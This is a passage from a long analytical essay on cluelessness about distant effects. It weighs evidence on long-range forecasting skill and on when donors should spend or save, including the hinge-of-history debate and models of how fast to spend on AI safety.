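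Saving has unforeseeable effects too. A bank lends out the money, or a fund invests it in companies that change people's lives. The people who would have received a grant do something else. Whoever controls the fund in 30 years may use it well or badly. If we can't say whether a charity's total effects are good or bad, we can't say whether those of saving are either.

Premise 3, that the agent will be able to foresee effects at the decisive moment, is a claim about the later value of *r*. If the agent can say only that her skill, *r*, will then be between −0.1 and 0.9, and the later spread is 10, waiting is worth between −0.4 and 3.6 compared with a coin toss. Waiting is then better than an early action worth between −4.0 and 8.0 on some estimates and worse on others.

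Cluelessness nevertheless leads many people to hold back. Greaves observes that some people attracted to effective altruism don't donate much because they want to be more confident that they are doing good. Others hedge by giving less than they otherwise would. They don't necessarily believe that keeping the money will have better consequences. They may need the money or dislike taking risks, but those reasons are different from expecting better consequences.

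Elliott Thornley's winning entry in the 2026 competition describes how even a clueless agent might rule out some options. Suppose an agent has two estimates of the future and can't say how likely either is to be right. Project A is worth 10 on the first estimate and 0 on the second, project B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and saving is worth 4 on both. She can't rank saving against either project. But if she tosses a coin to choose between the projects, she can expect 5 on both estimates, which is better than saving. If saving were worth 6, this argument wouldn't rule it out.

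One of the judges doubted that people could identify such options in practice, and thought that Thornley's method gave only weak support to the options that remained. An option can be the best on one estimate and terrible on another. *Results* reports that the competition didn't significantly change the minds of the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni. Both had helped develop the arguments that the entrants were criticising.

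### Simulations of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap*, another entry in the competition, tested the policy of holding back when options can't be compared. It appeared on the forum on 3 July 2026, according to another copy of the post, and is not peer-reviewed. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote all the essay and code. The person who posted it says he read both and reproduced the results. The code is public, and readers can check much of the reasoning by hand.

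In the first simulation, an agent chose on each of 500 turns between ten projects and a safe option worth zero. Each project's true value came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about half the projects did harm. When an agent tried a project, it received a noisy report of that project's value. Four kinds of agent each went through 300 runs.

| Agent | How it chose | Average total value |
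|---|---|---|
| Precise | Started from one probability distribution and updated it | About 661 |
| Free-picking | Had a set of distributions and picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out | About 670 |
| Defaulting | Had the same set, but acted only if a project looked good on every distribution | 0 |
| Random | Picked projects at random | Near 0 |

The difference between 661 and 670 was no more than chance. Always choosing the best of the ten projects would have earned about 770 on average, so both agents did well. The free-picking agent started with eleven options it couldn't rule out, and after 100 turns fewer than two remained on average.

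The defaulting agent did not act in any of the 300 runs. Its starting estimates of each project's average value ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, so every project looked bad on at least one estimate. Because it never tried a project, it never received reports that could have narrowed the range.

Anyone could have predicted this result from the agent's rule without running the simulation. If its estimates had all started above zero, it would have acted on the first turn. The comparison with the free-picking agent is more informative, because the two started with the same beliefs. The defaulting agent lost everything because of how it responded to being unable to compare its options. But the free-picking agent needed a report after every action to succeed, and the tram campaigner gets none on her early advertisements.

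The second simulation removed the reports. An agent chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learned the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess produced an average value of 0.001, which was within the margin of error, and tossing a coin did no better. Doing nothing produced zero and avoided the risk. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such choices and advises his critics to stop disputing the point.

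Critics needn't concede much because of this result. The programme generated the agent's best guess independently of the truth, so the agent had zero forecast skill by design, and the result is what the formula gives when *r* is 0. People who make the forecasting reply believe that real forecasts are at least slightly better than that, and the simulation provides no evidence about whether they are.

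In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field and earn 1 a turn, or explore an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field turns out to be worth 2 a turn. Otherwise the agent loses 50 once and goes back to the familiar field. Over *T* turns, an agent that explores gains about *T* if it succeeds and loses about 50 if it fails, so exploring is better when *p* is above roughly 50/(*T* + 50). The essay's exact thresholds are 84% for 10 turns, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500. An agent that can say only that *p* is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if it has 500 turns, because the whole range is above 9%.

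DiGiovanni replied under the post that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He had claimed only that concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to favour any option over another, including inaction, and that we may have other reasons for choosing. The person who posted the essay accepted that the series doesn't strongly favour inaction, but he still thought that acting is better because people learn from it.

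DiGiovanni also argued that the agent has to discover every consideration that could change whether an action does more good than harm, which might take a very long time. And real agents don't know how many turns they have. If *T* could be anywhere from 100 to 500, an agent whose lowest estimate of *p* is 15% can no longer be sure that exploring is better. At 15%, exploring gains about 32 over 500 turns but loses about 28 over 100.

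## How well people have forecast distant effects

A forecast skill of 0.1 can be enough to justify acting early, so it matters a lot whether real forecasters do better than zero. The campaigner has to predict how much difference each slogan would make. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on Manifund by the economist David Bernard, calls predictions of such differences "impact" forecasts. It notes that most research is about "state" forecasts, which predict events, such as whether a government will fall.

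Event forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence about premise 1. They can show that some things stay predictable for decades, but not that anyone can tell which action would change them.

### Political forecasts up to five years ahead

In the late twentieth century, Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics to make forecasts about some 60 countries. Each forecast about 17 outcomes for four countries, two of them outside their field. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether a country's largest party would lose seats, hold steady or gain, and whether its economic growth would speed up.

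*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), a review by Luke Muehlhauser for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reproduces the scores that Tetlock published in 2005. Specialists forecasting in their own field predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. The share of variation is roughly the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so the correlations were about 0.40 and 0.35. Outside their field, they were about 0.37 and 0.35.

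Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Open Philanthropy points out that the decline was smaller than this suggests. A more damaging result is that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader or policy and the state of the economy. Much of their skill may have come from knowing what usually happens.

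In a later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, most questions closed within six months. On one measure of accuracy, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. The *superforecasters*, people with the best records, did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored these in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* once the 25 years were up. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidate countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, and another 40 people answered questions about whether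 borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The researchers used the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The main baseline used the actual frequency of such events as the probability for every country. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

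| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' scores and the baseline's both get worse with time, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below the baseline's at five years but only about 12% below it at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the baseline's at 25 years.

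Rankings show the same difference between the topics. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues in effect paired each country that acquired nuclear weapons with each one that didn't. The specialists gave the higher probability to the right country in 98% of pairs at five years and 97% at 25, while the other forecasters' share fell from 93% to 89%. On borders the share fell from 86% to 75%. The published averages and spreads imply that the correlation between forecast and outcome at 25 years was about 0.7 for the nuclear specialists, 0.5 for the other forecasters on the same questions, and 0.4 on borders, down from about 0.6 at five years.

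The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons was easier to predict than border changes because a state needs a few well-defined things to get the weapons, whereas borders change for many reasons that differ from case to case. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

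Those three countries account for every correct prediction that a state would go nuclear. The 1988 group included only four nuclear specialists, and the 1997 group included 11. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear, on average. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the value of expertise would have been close to zero if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the others. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but a single attack would have reversed the result.

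Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where change was rare but not too rare. They attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their study shows that people can predict some political events 25 years ahead, but it gives little idea of how many events are as predictable as the spread of nuclear weapons.

The data also suggest two ways to improve distant forecasts. The first is to average several people's forecasts, which helped most at 25 years. The second is to raise estimates enough as the period gets longer, since forecasters tended to raise them too little. A 10% risk over five years, if it stays constant, becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave lower 25-year forecasts than this formula implies.

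### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Tetlock's questions had clear answers, but most old forecasts can't be clearly judged right or wrong. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate they would have to be. Muehlhauser looked for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Few forecasters had said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. He also usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether a correct one had been difficult to make.

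Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of old forecasts, which had its own problems. The contractors who did the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, someone predicted in 1975 which large antennas would be in use for deep-space communication in 1985. The antennas had been in place since 1972, so the contractors marked the forecast wrong by 13 years.

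Economic statistics avoid many of these problems because governments have collected them for a long time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested six statistical models on ten economic variables in many countries. Some simple models were reasonably well *calibrated* at 10 and 25 years, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. But calibration is different from skill. For variables that drift without returning to a norm, the model that did well was a random walk, which in its simplest form predicts that the future value will equal today's, with a margin of error that grows the further ahead it forecasts. A planner can use this model to estimate how uncertain the future is, but not to choose between two actions.

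### Predicting the results of experiments

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to different treatments at random, so any difference in average results beyond chance is caused by the treatment. If other people predict the results beforehand, researchers can check these impact forecasts against the results.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment on online workers for *Predicting experimental results*. The 15 treatments differed by about a paragraph of instructions, and the economists asked 208 academics to predict how the workers would perform under each. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. Individual academics were much less accurate, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast.

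Expertise made little difference. According to *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post about the experiment, professors were off by an average of 169 points, doctoral students by 171 and undergraduates by 187. The academics were not clearly better than non-experts at ranking the treatments. The campaigner also needs to rank, so she may not need to hire a professor.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined all 100 projects posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect, but forecasters tended to overestimate its size. Academics did slightly better than others, though expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so an adviser's confidence is not a good reason to choose him.

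Forecasters who exaggerate every effect by the same proportion still rank the actions correctly, but they overestimate the value of acting now compared with saving the money. Suppose a consultant correctly says that one leaflet will gain twice as many votes as another, but doubles both figures. He would lead the campaigner to the better leaflet, but he might also persuade her to spend money now that would have done more good in the last month of the campaign.

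In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis directly tested whether forecasters can pick the better of two policies. He collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on subjects from psychotherapy to vaccination. Individual academics picked the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If effects and forecasts follow bell curves, that corresponds to a skill of about 0.45. Their true skill may be a little higher, because trials measure effects imprecisely and the policy that does better in a trial will sometimes be the worse one.

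*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) covers 104 papers in which more than 41,000 people forecast study results. Some ways of combining their forecasts picked the better of two policies more often than guessing would, but the paper describes performance on some tasks as weak to moderate. As an example of how badly experts can do, it cites an experiment on honesty in which researchers gave strangers "lost" wallets and counted how many they returned.

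| Money in the wallet | Returned, according to economists' forecasts | Actually returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists expected that putting more money in a wallet would make people very slightly less likely to return it, but it made them more likely to. Someone who relied on these forecasts to get more wallets back would have put no money in them.

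Early evidence doesn't always correct such mistakes. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, some people learned that a pilot of the programme had found no effect, but on average this didn't significantly change their forecasts. People who claimed no expertise did lower their forecasts, but self-described experts were especially unlikely to change theirs. A campaigner who pays for a trial of her messages should therefore decide beforehand what result would change her mind.

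### Effects at least five years ahead

The experiments with online workers and lost wallets measured effects that appear quickly, but a planner with a distant goal also needs to know about effects that last for years.

Bernard proposed a study of longer-lasting effects. The completed study drew on seven randomised trials that had measured effects over at least five years. It collected 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects from 511 people, including experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public. The experienced forecasters and academics were both more accurate than the public. The forecasters also did better than the academics on the main measure, partly because they were better calibrated.

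But neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. The researchers also gave some randomly chosen forecasters advice about good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place. They found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy.

Whether this supports premise 1 depends on the benchmark. If the campaigner can do as well with a rule that extrapolates from earlier results as with an expert, she has a cheap way to choose between actions and no reason to call their effects unpredictable. A rule that predicts the same effect for every programme wouldn't help her choose, because it can't rank them. The result is a stronger reason not to pay for expert advice than not to act early.

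One way to forecast a programme's distant effects is to use its early results. *Estimating long term treatment effects* tests a method that starts with records of both early and late outcomes. Researchers use these records to learn, for example, how school attendance is related to adult income. They then measure a new programme's effect on attendance and use that to predict its effect on income. The study compared predictions made this way with the long-run results of nine trials in developing countries. The predictions tended to be too low across several versions of the method.

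This could happen if a programme affects incomes in ways that early measurements miss. Suppose a school programme adds £100 a year to adult income through better attendance and £50 through better health. A method that tracks only attendance would predict £100 instead of £150. If most programmes have such unmeasured benefits, someone who relies on early results will underestimate how much good acting early does, which is the opposite of the mistake that DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasters made.

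An average error doesn't show whether the method ranks programmes correctly, though. Fading changes the ranking only when effects fade at different rates. If one programme raises incomes by £100 at first and another by £60, and both effects halve every five years, the first stays ahead. If the first effect disappears and the second lasts, the order reverses.

A forecaster may know about a programme's late effect only through its early effect. In that case, in the standard bell-curve model,

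skill at predicting late effects = skill at predicting early effects × correlation between early and late effects.

If Otis's academics have a skill of 0.45 for early effects, and early and late effects have a correlation of 0.5, their skill for late effects is about 0.22. Their skill for late effects is zero if the correlation is zero, and negative if the programmes that do best at first tend to do worst in the end. In the negative case, the campaigner would do better to ignore their forecasts. The correlation can't be worked out from the average error in the nine trials or from the comparison with simple benchmarks.

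### How selection affects the record

Researchers can score a forecast only if somebody has measured the outcome, and outcomes that are well defined and change slowly are easier to measure. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, for example, but nobody measures how many people trust their neighbours because of a leaflet they read 20 years ago. The scored questions are therefore probably easier to answer than the ones a planner with a distant goal faces.

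Long trials have their own selection problem. Following thousands of people for decades is expensive, so researchers are more likely to do it when they expect an effect to last. Suppose early benefits last in 50 of 100 programmes, and researchers correctly predict 70% of the time whether a programme's benefits will last. If they follow up only the 50 programmes whose benefits they expect to last, the benefits will last in 35 and fade in 15. Readers of those trials would think that early benefits last 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

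Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. A programme usually reaches a trial only after several people have judged it promising, so the obviously bad ideas are already gone. The programmes that remain are harder to rank than the full range of actions an agent could take. The campaigner might be unable to choose between two professional slogans but quite sure that both are better than one that insults drivers. Premise 1 covers all available actions, including the insulting slogan, but trials rarely test whether people can rule out such actions.

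### Forecast skill at 1, 5 and 20 years

The table gives the range of skill found in these studies. The figures come from different people, questions and methods, so the rows don't show how one forecaster's skill changes with time.

| Time ahead | Events | Effects of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | About 0.4 for Tetlock's experts | About 0.45 for one academic and up to 0.77 for the average of many, though some of these effects took less or more than a year |
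| About 5 years | 0.35 to 0.65 | Experts did better than the public, but no correlation is available |
| 20 years or more | 0.4 to 0.7 on nuclear weapons and borders | No figure can be given |

Some analysts use a model to extend such estimates much further. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* assumes that forecasts get noisier the further ahead they reach, and so should be given less weight. In the preferred version of the model, the expected value of a predicted effect shrinks to 10% of the prediction after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years. If the effects and errors follow bell curves and the starting expectation is zero, this percentage equals the square of the forecast skill. The 10% figure therefore implies a skill of about 0.32 after 561 years, which is close to what Tetlock's experts achieved on political events over three to five years. That seems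 far too optimistic, and the author warns that the estimates are very uncertain and depend heavily on how the model is built.

In most of the settings that researchers have tested, premise 1 is false for effects that appear within about a year. The tram campaigner could use this finding if she can learn how voters react to a slogan soon after seeing it, but she would still have to show that the reaction lasts until the vote. These studies don't directly support any estimate of forecasting skill for effects 20 years away, including an estimate of zero.

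## Spending now or later on the long-term future

Some donors want to help people who will live centuries from now, although no one has measured forecasting skill over anything close to that long. *Longtermists* think our actions matter most for their effect on the far future. Many worry most about *existential risks*, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They disagree about whether to spend money on reducing these risks today or invest it for later generations to spend.

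### Whether this is the most influential time

Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that this is probably false. He measures a time's influence by how much good a donor can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time instead of investing it. This depends on what people know as well as what they could change, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's whole future, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time in this sense.

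MacAskill first argues from base rates. Before looking at any evidence, you should consider yourself equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, you would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if you are among them as if you are not. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about three for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance. The arguments that AI or engineered diseases make this century decisive are informal, so he doubts they can be anywhere near strong enough.

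He also suspects that people who reach this conclusion are mistaken. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who consider the question decides, wrongly, that they are among the most influential people ever. Even if everyone who really is that influential notices, someone who reaches the conclusion has only about a one in 100,000 chance of being right.

But we know more about our place in history than this suggests. Economic growth can't continue at its present rate for long. MacAskill calculates that 2% growth for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is one in 1,000 for each century, compared with one in 10 million if every century of the next billion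 years were equally likely. MacAskill considers this the best argument for the other side, but it applies equally to the next few centuries, and a donor can save for those.

His second argument is that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and had never heard of most existential risks. We would rather such a person had passed their money to us than spent it. Even in 1970, nobody knew about nuclear winter, and there was little a donor could do about AI. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants should be able to spend our money better than we can.

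### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that the first argument assumes humanity will survive. People who call the present the hinge of history usually mean that humanity might not survive. MacAskill's version of the claim includes a vast future population, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

If we assume only that the *expected* number of future people is vast, the probability that ours is the most influential generation left is no longer tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ours is the last generation and a 90% chance that a million more follow. The expected number of later generations is 900,000, but the chance that ours is the most influential one left is just over 10%, because ours is the most influential one left if no generation follows it. Someone who calculated about one in 900,000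 would have divided 1 by the average number of generations, instead of averaging 1 divided by each possible number. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance of being the last generation raises MacAskill's lowest estimate by at least 13 orders of magnitude.

This doesn't show that spending now is worthwhile, since the last generation might be unable to prevent its own extinction. But a donor who saves money for later generations can help them only if they exist.

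Against the second argument, Mogensen points out that a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same date. Suppose that in 1900 a pound did 1 unit of good whether a donor spent or invested it, and that today it does 10 units either way. Direct spending has become ten times as effective, but the donor still has no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill's evidence is mostly about how much more effective direct spending has become.

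Mogensen also can't tell where MacAskill draws the line between investment and direct spending. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting people who want to help everyone impartially as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment meant any spending for the sake of the distant future, longtermists would be investing whenever they acted on their beliefs.

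### How a fund grows and how it can disappear

Patient donors expect their savings to grow, while premise 2 requires only that the savings keep their value. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy grows sevenfold over the same period. The economist Philip Trammell told 80,000 Hours that a hundred-year lease on a piece of land costs about 90% as much as owning it, so a patient buyer can in effect get the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the price.

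But a fund may not last. *Should patient philanthropists invest differently* lists three reasons even someone who values all generations equally should discount the future. Extinction or economic collapse could make the money useless, a government or thief could take it, or later trustees could spend it on something else. The table combines these into a single yearly chance of losing everything.

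| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Chance that it lasts 200 years | Expected value of £1 after 200 years, at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | £17,300 |
| 1% | 13% | £2,300 |
| 2% | 1.8% | £304 |
| 5% | 0.004% | £0.61 |

Premise 2 holds on average if a fund's yearly risk of failing is below about 4.8%. But even at a 2% risk, more than 98 funds in 100 fail, and the average comes entirely from the few that become enormous. A fund 17,000 times as large probably won't do 17,000 times as much good. If the good it does rises with the square root of the money, waiting is worthwhile only when the yearly risk is below 2.4%.

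Investment growth also matters less if the people a donor wants to help could earn it themselves. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares investing $10 billion for a century with giving it to poor people who invest it at the same 7%. Either way, the money grows to about $8.7 trillion, but if the recipients invest it, they control it throughout. A defender of waiting can answer that most recipients would spend the money much sooner. That answer is more convincing if the donor cares about people not yet born, who can't receive a gift today.

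### Dividing a fund between periods

Spending nothing before the decisive moment may be wrong even if that moment is much more influential than the present, because the first few pounds spent on a problem usually do more good than the next few.

Suppose a donor has 100 units to divide between two periods, and the later period is nine times as influential. With *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, so the value of one more unit is the period's influence divided by what is already spent there. The donor should divide the fund so that an extra unit does equal good in either period. If *x* is early spending, that means

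1/*x* = 9/(100 − *x*),

so *x* is 10. The donor should spend 10 now and 90 later.

Treating the good done as exactly logarithmic in spending makes spending nothing in any period infinitely bad, which exaggerates the case for dividing the fund. If other people spend 1 unit in each period anyway, the best division of 100 units is 9.2 now and 90.8 later. A donor who saved everything would need about 118 units to do as much good as 100 units divided this way.

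With logarithmic returns, interest doesn't affect how money should be split between spending now and saving. If savings double before the second period, each unit saved buys twice as much, but each purchase is half as useful because spending in that period has also doubled. The 17,000-fold growth of a fund is therefore not in itself a reason to save a larger share of it.

For donors who can spend at any time, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives the best share of a fund to spend each year, a result it credits to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

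(*rη* − *r* + *d*) / *η*.

Here *r* is the interest rate, *d* is the discount rate, and *η* measures how quickly returns diminish. When *η* is 1, returns are logarithmic and the share is *d*. The table uses 5% interest and a 1% discount rate.

| *η* | Value of an extra pound after spending doubles | Best share to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | None, because further delay is always better |
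| 0.9 | 54% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 3% |

In the first row, the donor would wait forever, which can't be right for anyone who wants the money to do some good. In the other rows, some spending should start at once.

Spending everything at one moment is best if returns don't diminish at all, or if a project achieves nothing without some minimum amount of funding. For example, if a vaccine factory costs 95 units, a donor who spends 10 units at one time and 90 at another can't build it.

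### What other donors do

A donor may also be right to spend nothing early because others are already spending enough. In the two-period example, once other people spend 12.5 units or more in each period, the donor should save all 100 units and leave the early spending to them.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) took other funders into account. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studied two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder does all the early spending and leaves the later spending to the patient one. The impatient funder also benefits from moving first, because he can use up his own money sooner knowing that the other will pay for the later years.

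This result is the strongest support for spending nothing now, and it holds even if the effects of early spending are predictable. Trammell used it to examine proposals to make American charitable funds pay out a minimum amount each year. When impatient funders hold most of a cause's money, a small, patient funder would find such a rule almost as bad as losing the whole fund, because it forces her to add to early spending that she already thinks is too high.

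During the Covid-19 pandemic, Trammell advised patient donors to keep saving. He expected most of the damage to occur within a few years, so governments and less patient donors had their own reasons to pay for the response. He would make an exception for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. *Phil Trammell*, a forum page about his ideas, says a donor should start spending once the gains from further investment only just balance the risk of losing the money, and should then divide the fund between spending and investment so that the two stay equally attractive.

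These rules are harder to apply to existential risks. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model or data showing how the cost of reducing such risks changes over time, so a donor can't tell whether the later period deserves a weight of 9 or 0.9. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, another forum essay, tentatively recommends spending over saving, both for people who think the next few decades are crucial and for those who don't, though it supports saving by the first group slightly more than by the second.

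### Whether waiting is the costlier mistake

Some people argue for spending now even if this probably isn't the most influential time. They think spending too early is a much smaller mistake than missing the best opportunity there will ever be, because it wastes some money but leaves our successors plenty of time to save more. They conclude that a fairly small chance that this is the most influential time is enough reason to spend now.

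Suppose a unit of money does 100 units of good at the most influential moment and 1 unit at any other time. That moment is either now or 50 years away, and savings earn 5% a year.

| | The moment is now | The moment is in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 100 | 1 |
| Invest for 50 years, then spend | 11.5 | 1,147 |

In this example, waiting by mistake loses 88.5 and spending by mistake loses 1,146. The donor should therefore spend now only if the chance that the moment has arrived is above 93%, which is the opposite of the argument's claim.

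The result changes if savings are less safe. With a 5% chance each year of losing the fund, its expected size hardly changes over time, and the donor should spend now if the chance that this is the decisive moment is above about 47%. If the moment is a million years away, no fund is likely to last that long, so spending now by mistake loses almost nothing. The argument therefore holds only if the later moment is out of reach or if other people will have refilled the fund by then. It also supports gradual spending better than spending everything, since a donor who has used a tenth of the fund can still save the rest.

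### Changing course and building capacity

Early work can also change what people are able to do later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord weighs several such effects against nearsightedness about distant threats, which favours working later.

Changing course is worth more the sooner it happens. If 100 researchers are working on the wrong problem, someone who redirects them after one year instead of ten saves 900 years of work. Early training is also more useful, because people can use a new skill for longer. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, though Ord expects it to level off once a movement has attracted the people easiest to reach. He warns that rapid growth might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

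Some work has to be done in sequence. A research programme with eight successive two-year stages takes 16 years however many people join it. If the threat is 20 years away, the work has to start within four years, even if the researchers can't yet see the threat clearly. Ord was least sure about this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

He thought it quite plausible that work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable when done early. If research on specific risks also loses nine-tenths of its value when done early, an early hour of work on growth or direction would be worth 100 times as much as an early hour of research on specific risks.

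Capacity-building falls between waiting and acting because it uses up resources now but leaves their final purpose open. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* recommends that people who favour waiting should study global priorities, build a movement, gain useful skills and save money, though only saving money is consistent with spending nothing.

Recruited donors can stop giving, just as a fund can be lost. Suppose a campaign costs £1,000 for each new donor it attracts, and each donor gives £200 a year. If 5% of the remaining donors drop out each year, each recruit gives £4,000 in total on average. If 20% drop out each year, the average is £1,000, which only covers the cost of recruiting them.

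Even direct work can build capacity. According to Ord, some early research may be needed to find out whether a risk is real, to attract academics or to keep supporters interested. The 80,000 Hours article adds that it isn't obvious that patient longtermists would spend much less on today's problems than urgent longtermists would, and that everyone who takes patience seriously would still spend something on them. In practice, then, the two groups disagree about what share to spend now.

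### How fast to spend on AI safety

The proportions spent now and later matter most when people have some idea of the deadline. In AI safety, many people plan around the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers. Both can lose value over time, and influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. The probability of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last purchases raise it only a little, while those in the middle raise it a lot. The funder chooses a spending schedule without knowing when AGI will arrive.

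Cook and Corlouer concluded that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its money each year, compared with actual spending of at most 3%. When they assumed a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard problem, the best rate in the 2020s was about 35% a year. With a median of 2040, it fell to about 8%. If the problem is hard and the deadline is near, the funder should spend quickly. If there is more time, a funder with too little money may do better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most.

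Another version of the model adds a "fire alarm" that gives the funder short notice of when AGI will arrive. The funder can then recognise the decisive moment, as premise 3 requires, and spend heavily in the last months. A year's warning, during which the funder spent 20% of the money, improved the model's measure of success by 56%. Yet the alarm also raised the best rate of spending *before* it sounded, perhaps because last-minute money does more good once earlier work has brought the funder to the steep part of the curve.

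A different model gives much lower spending rates than Cook and Corlouer's. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, donors save everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade. They start spending about 3% a year a few decades before the median date for AGI, and spend less afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another version of the same post, reports that the best rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is likely to come soon. One reason for the lower rates is that these donors can do good with whatever money is left after AGI arrives safely, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the probability of success.

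Cook and Corlouer's figures are now mainly of historical interest. They published them on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as an important funder. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt less than three weeks later, which shows how badly premise 2 can fail. They had assumed that available money was growing by 20% a year. In their tests, slower growth reduced the best rate of spending, but that rate stayed above what funders were spending at the time. Most of the decade their main results cover has also passed. In addition, MacAskill would now save for an intelligence explosion, which is a much more specific moment than some later century.

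### Questions to leave for later

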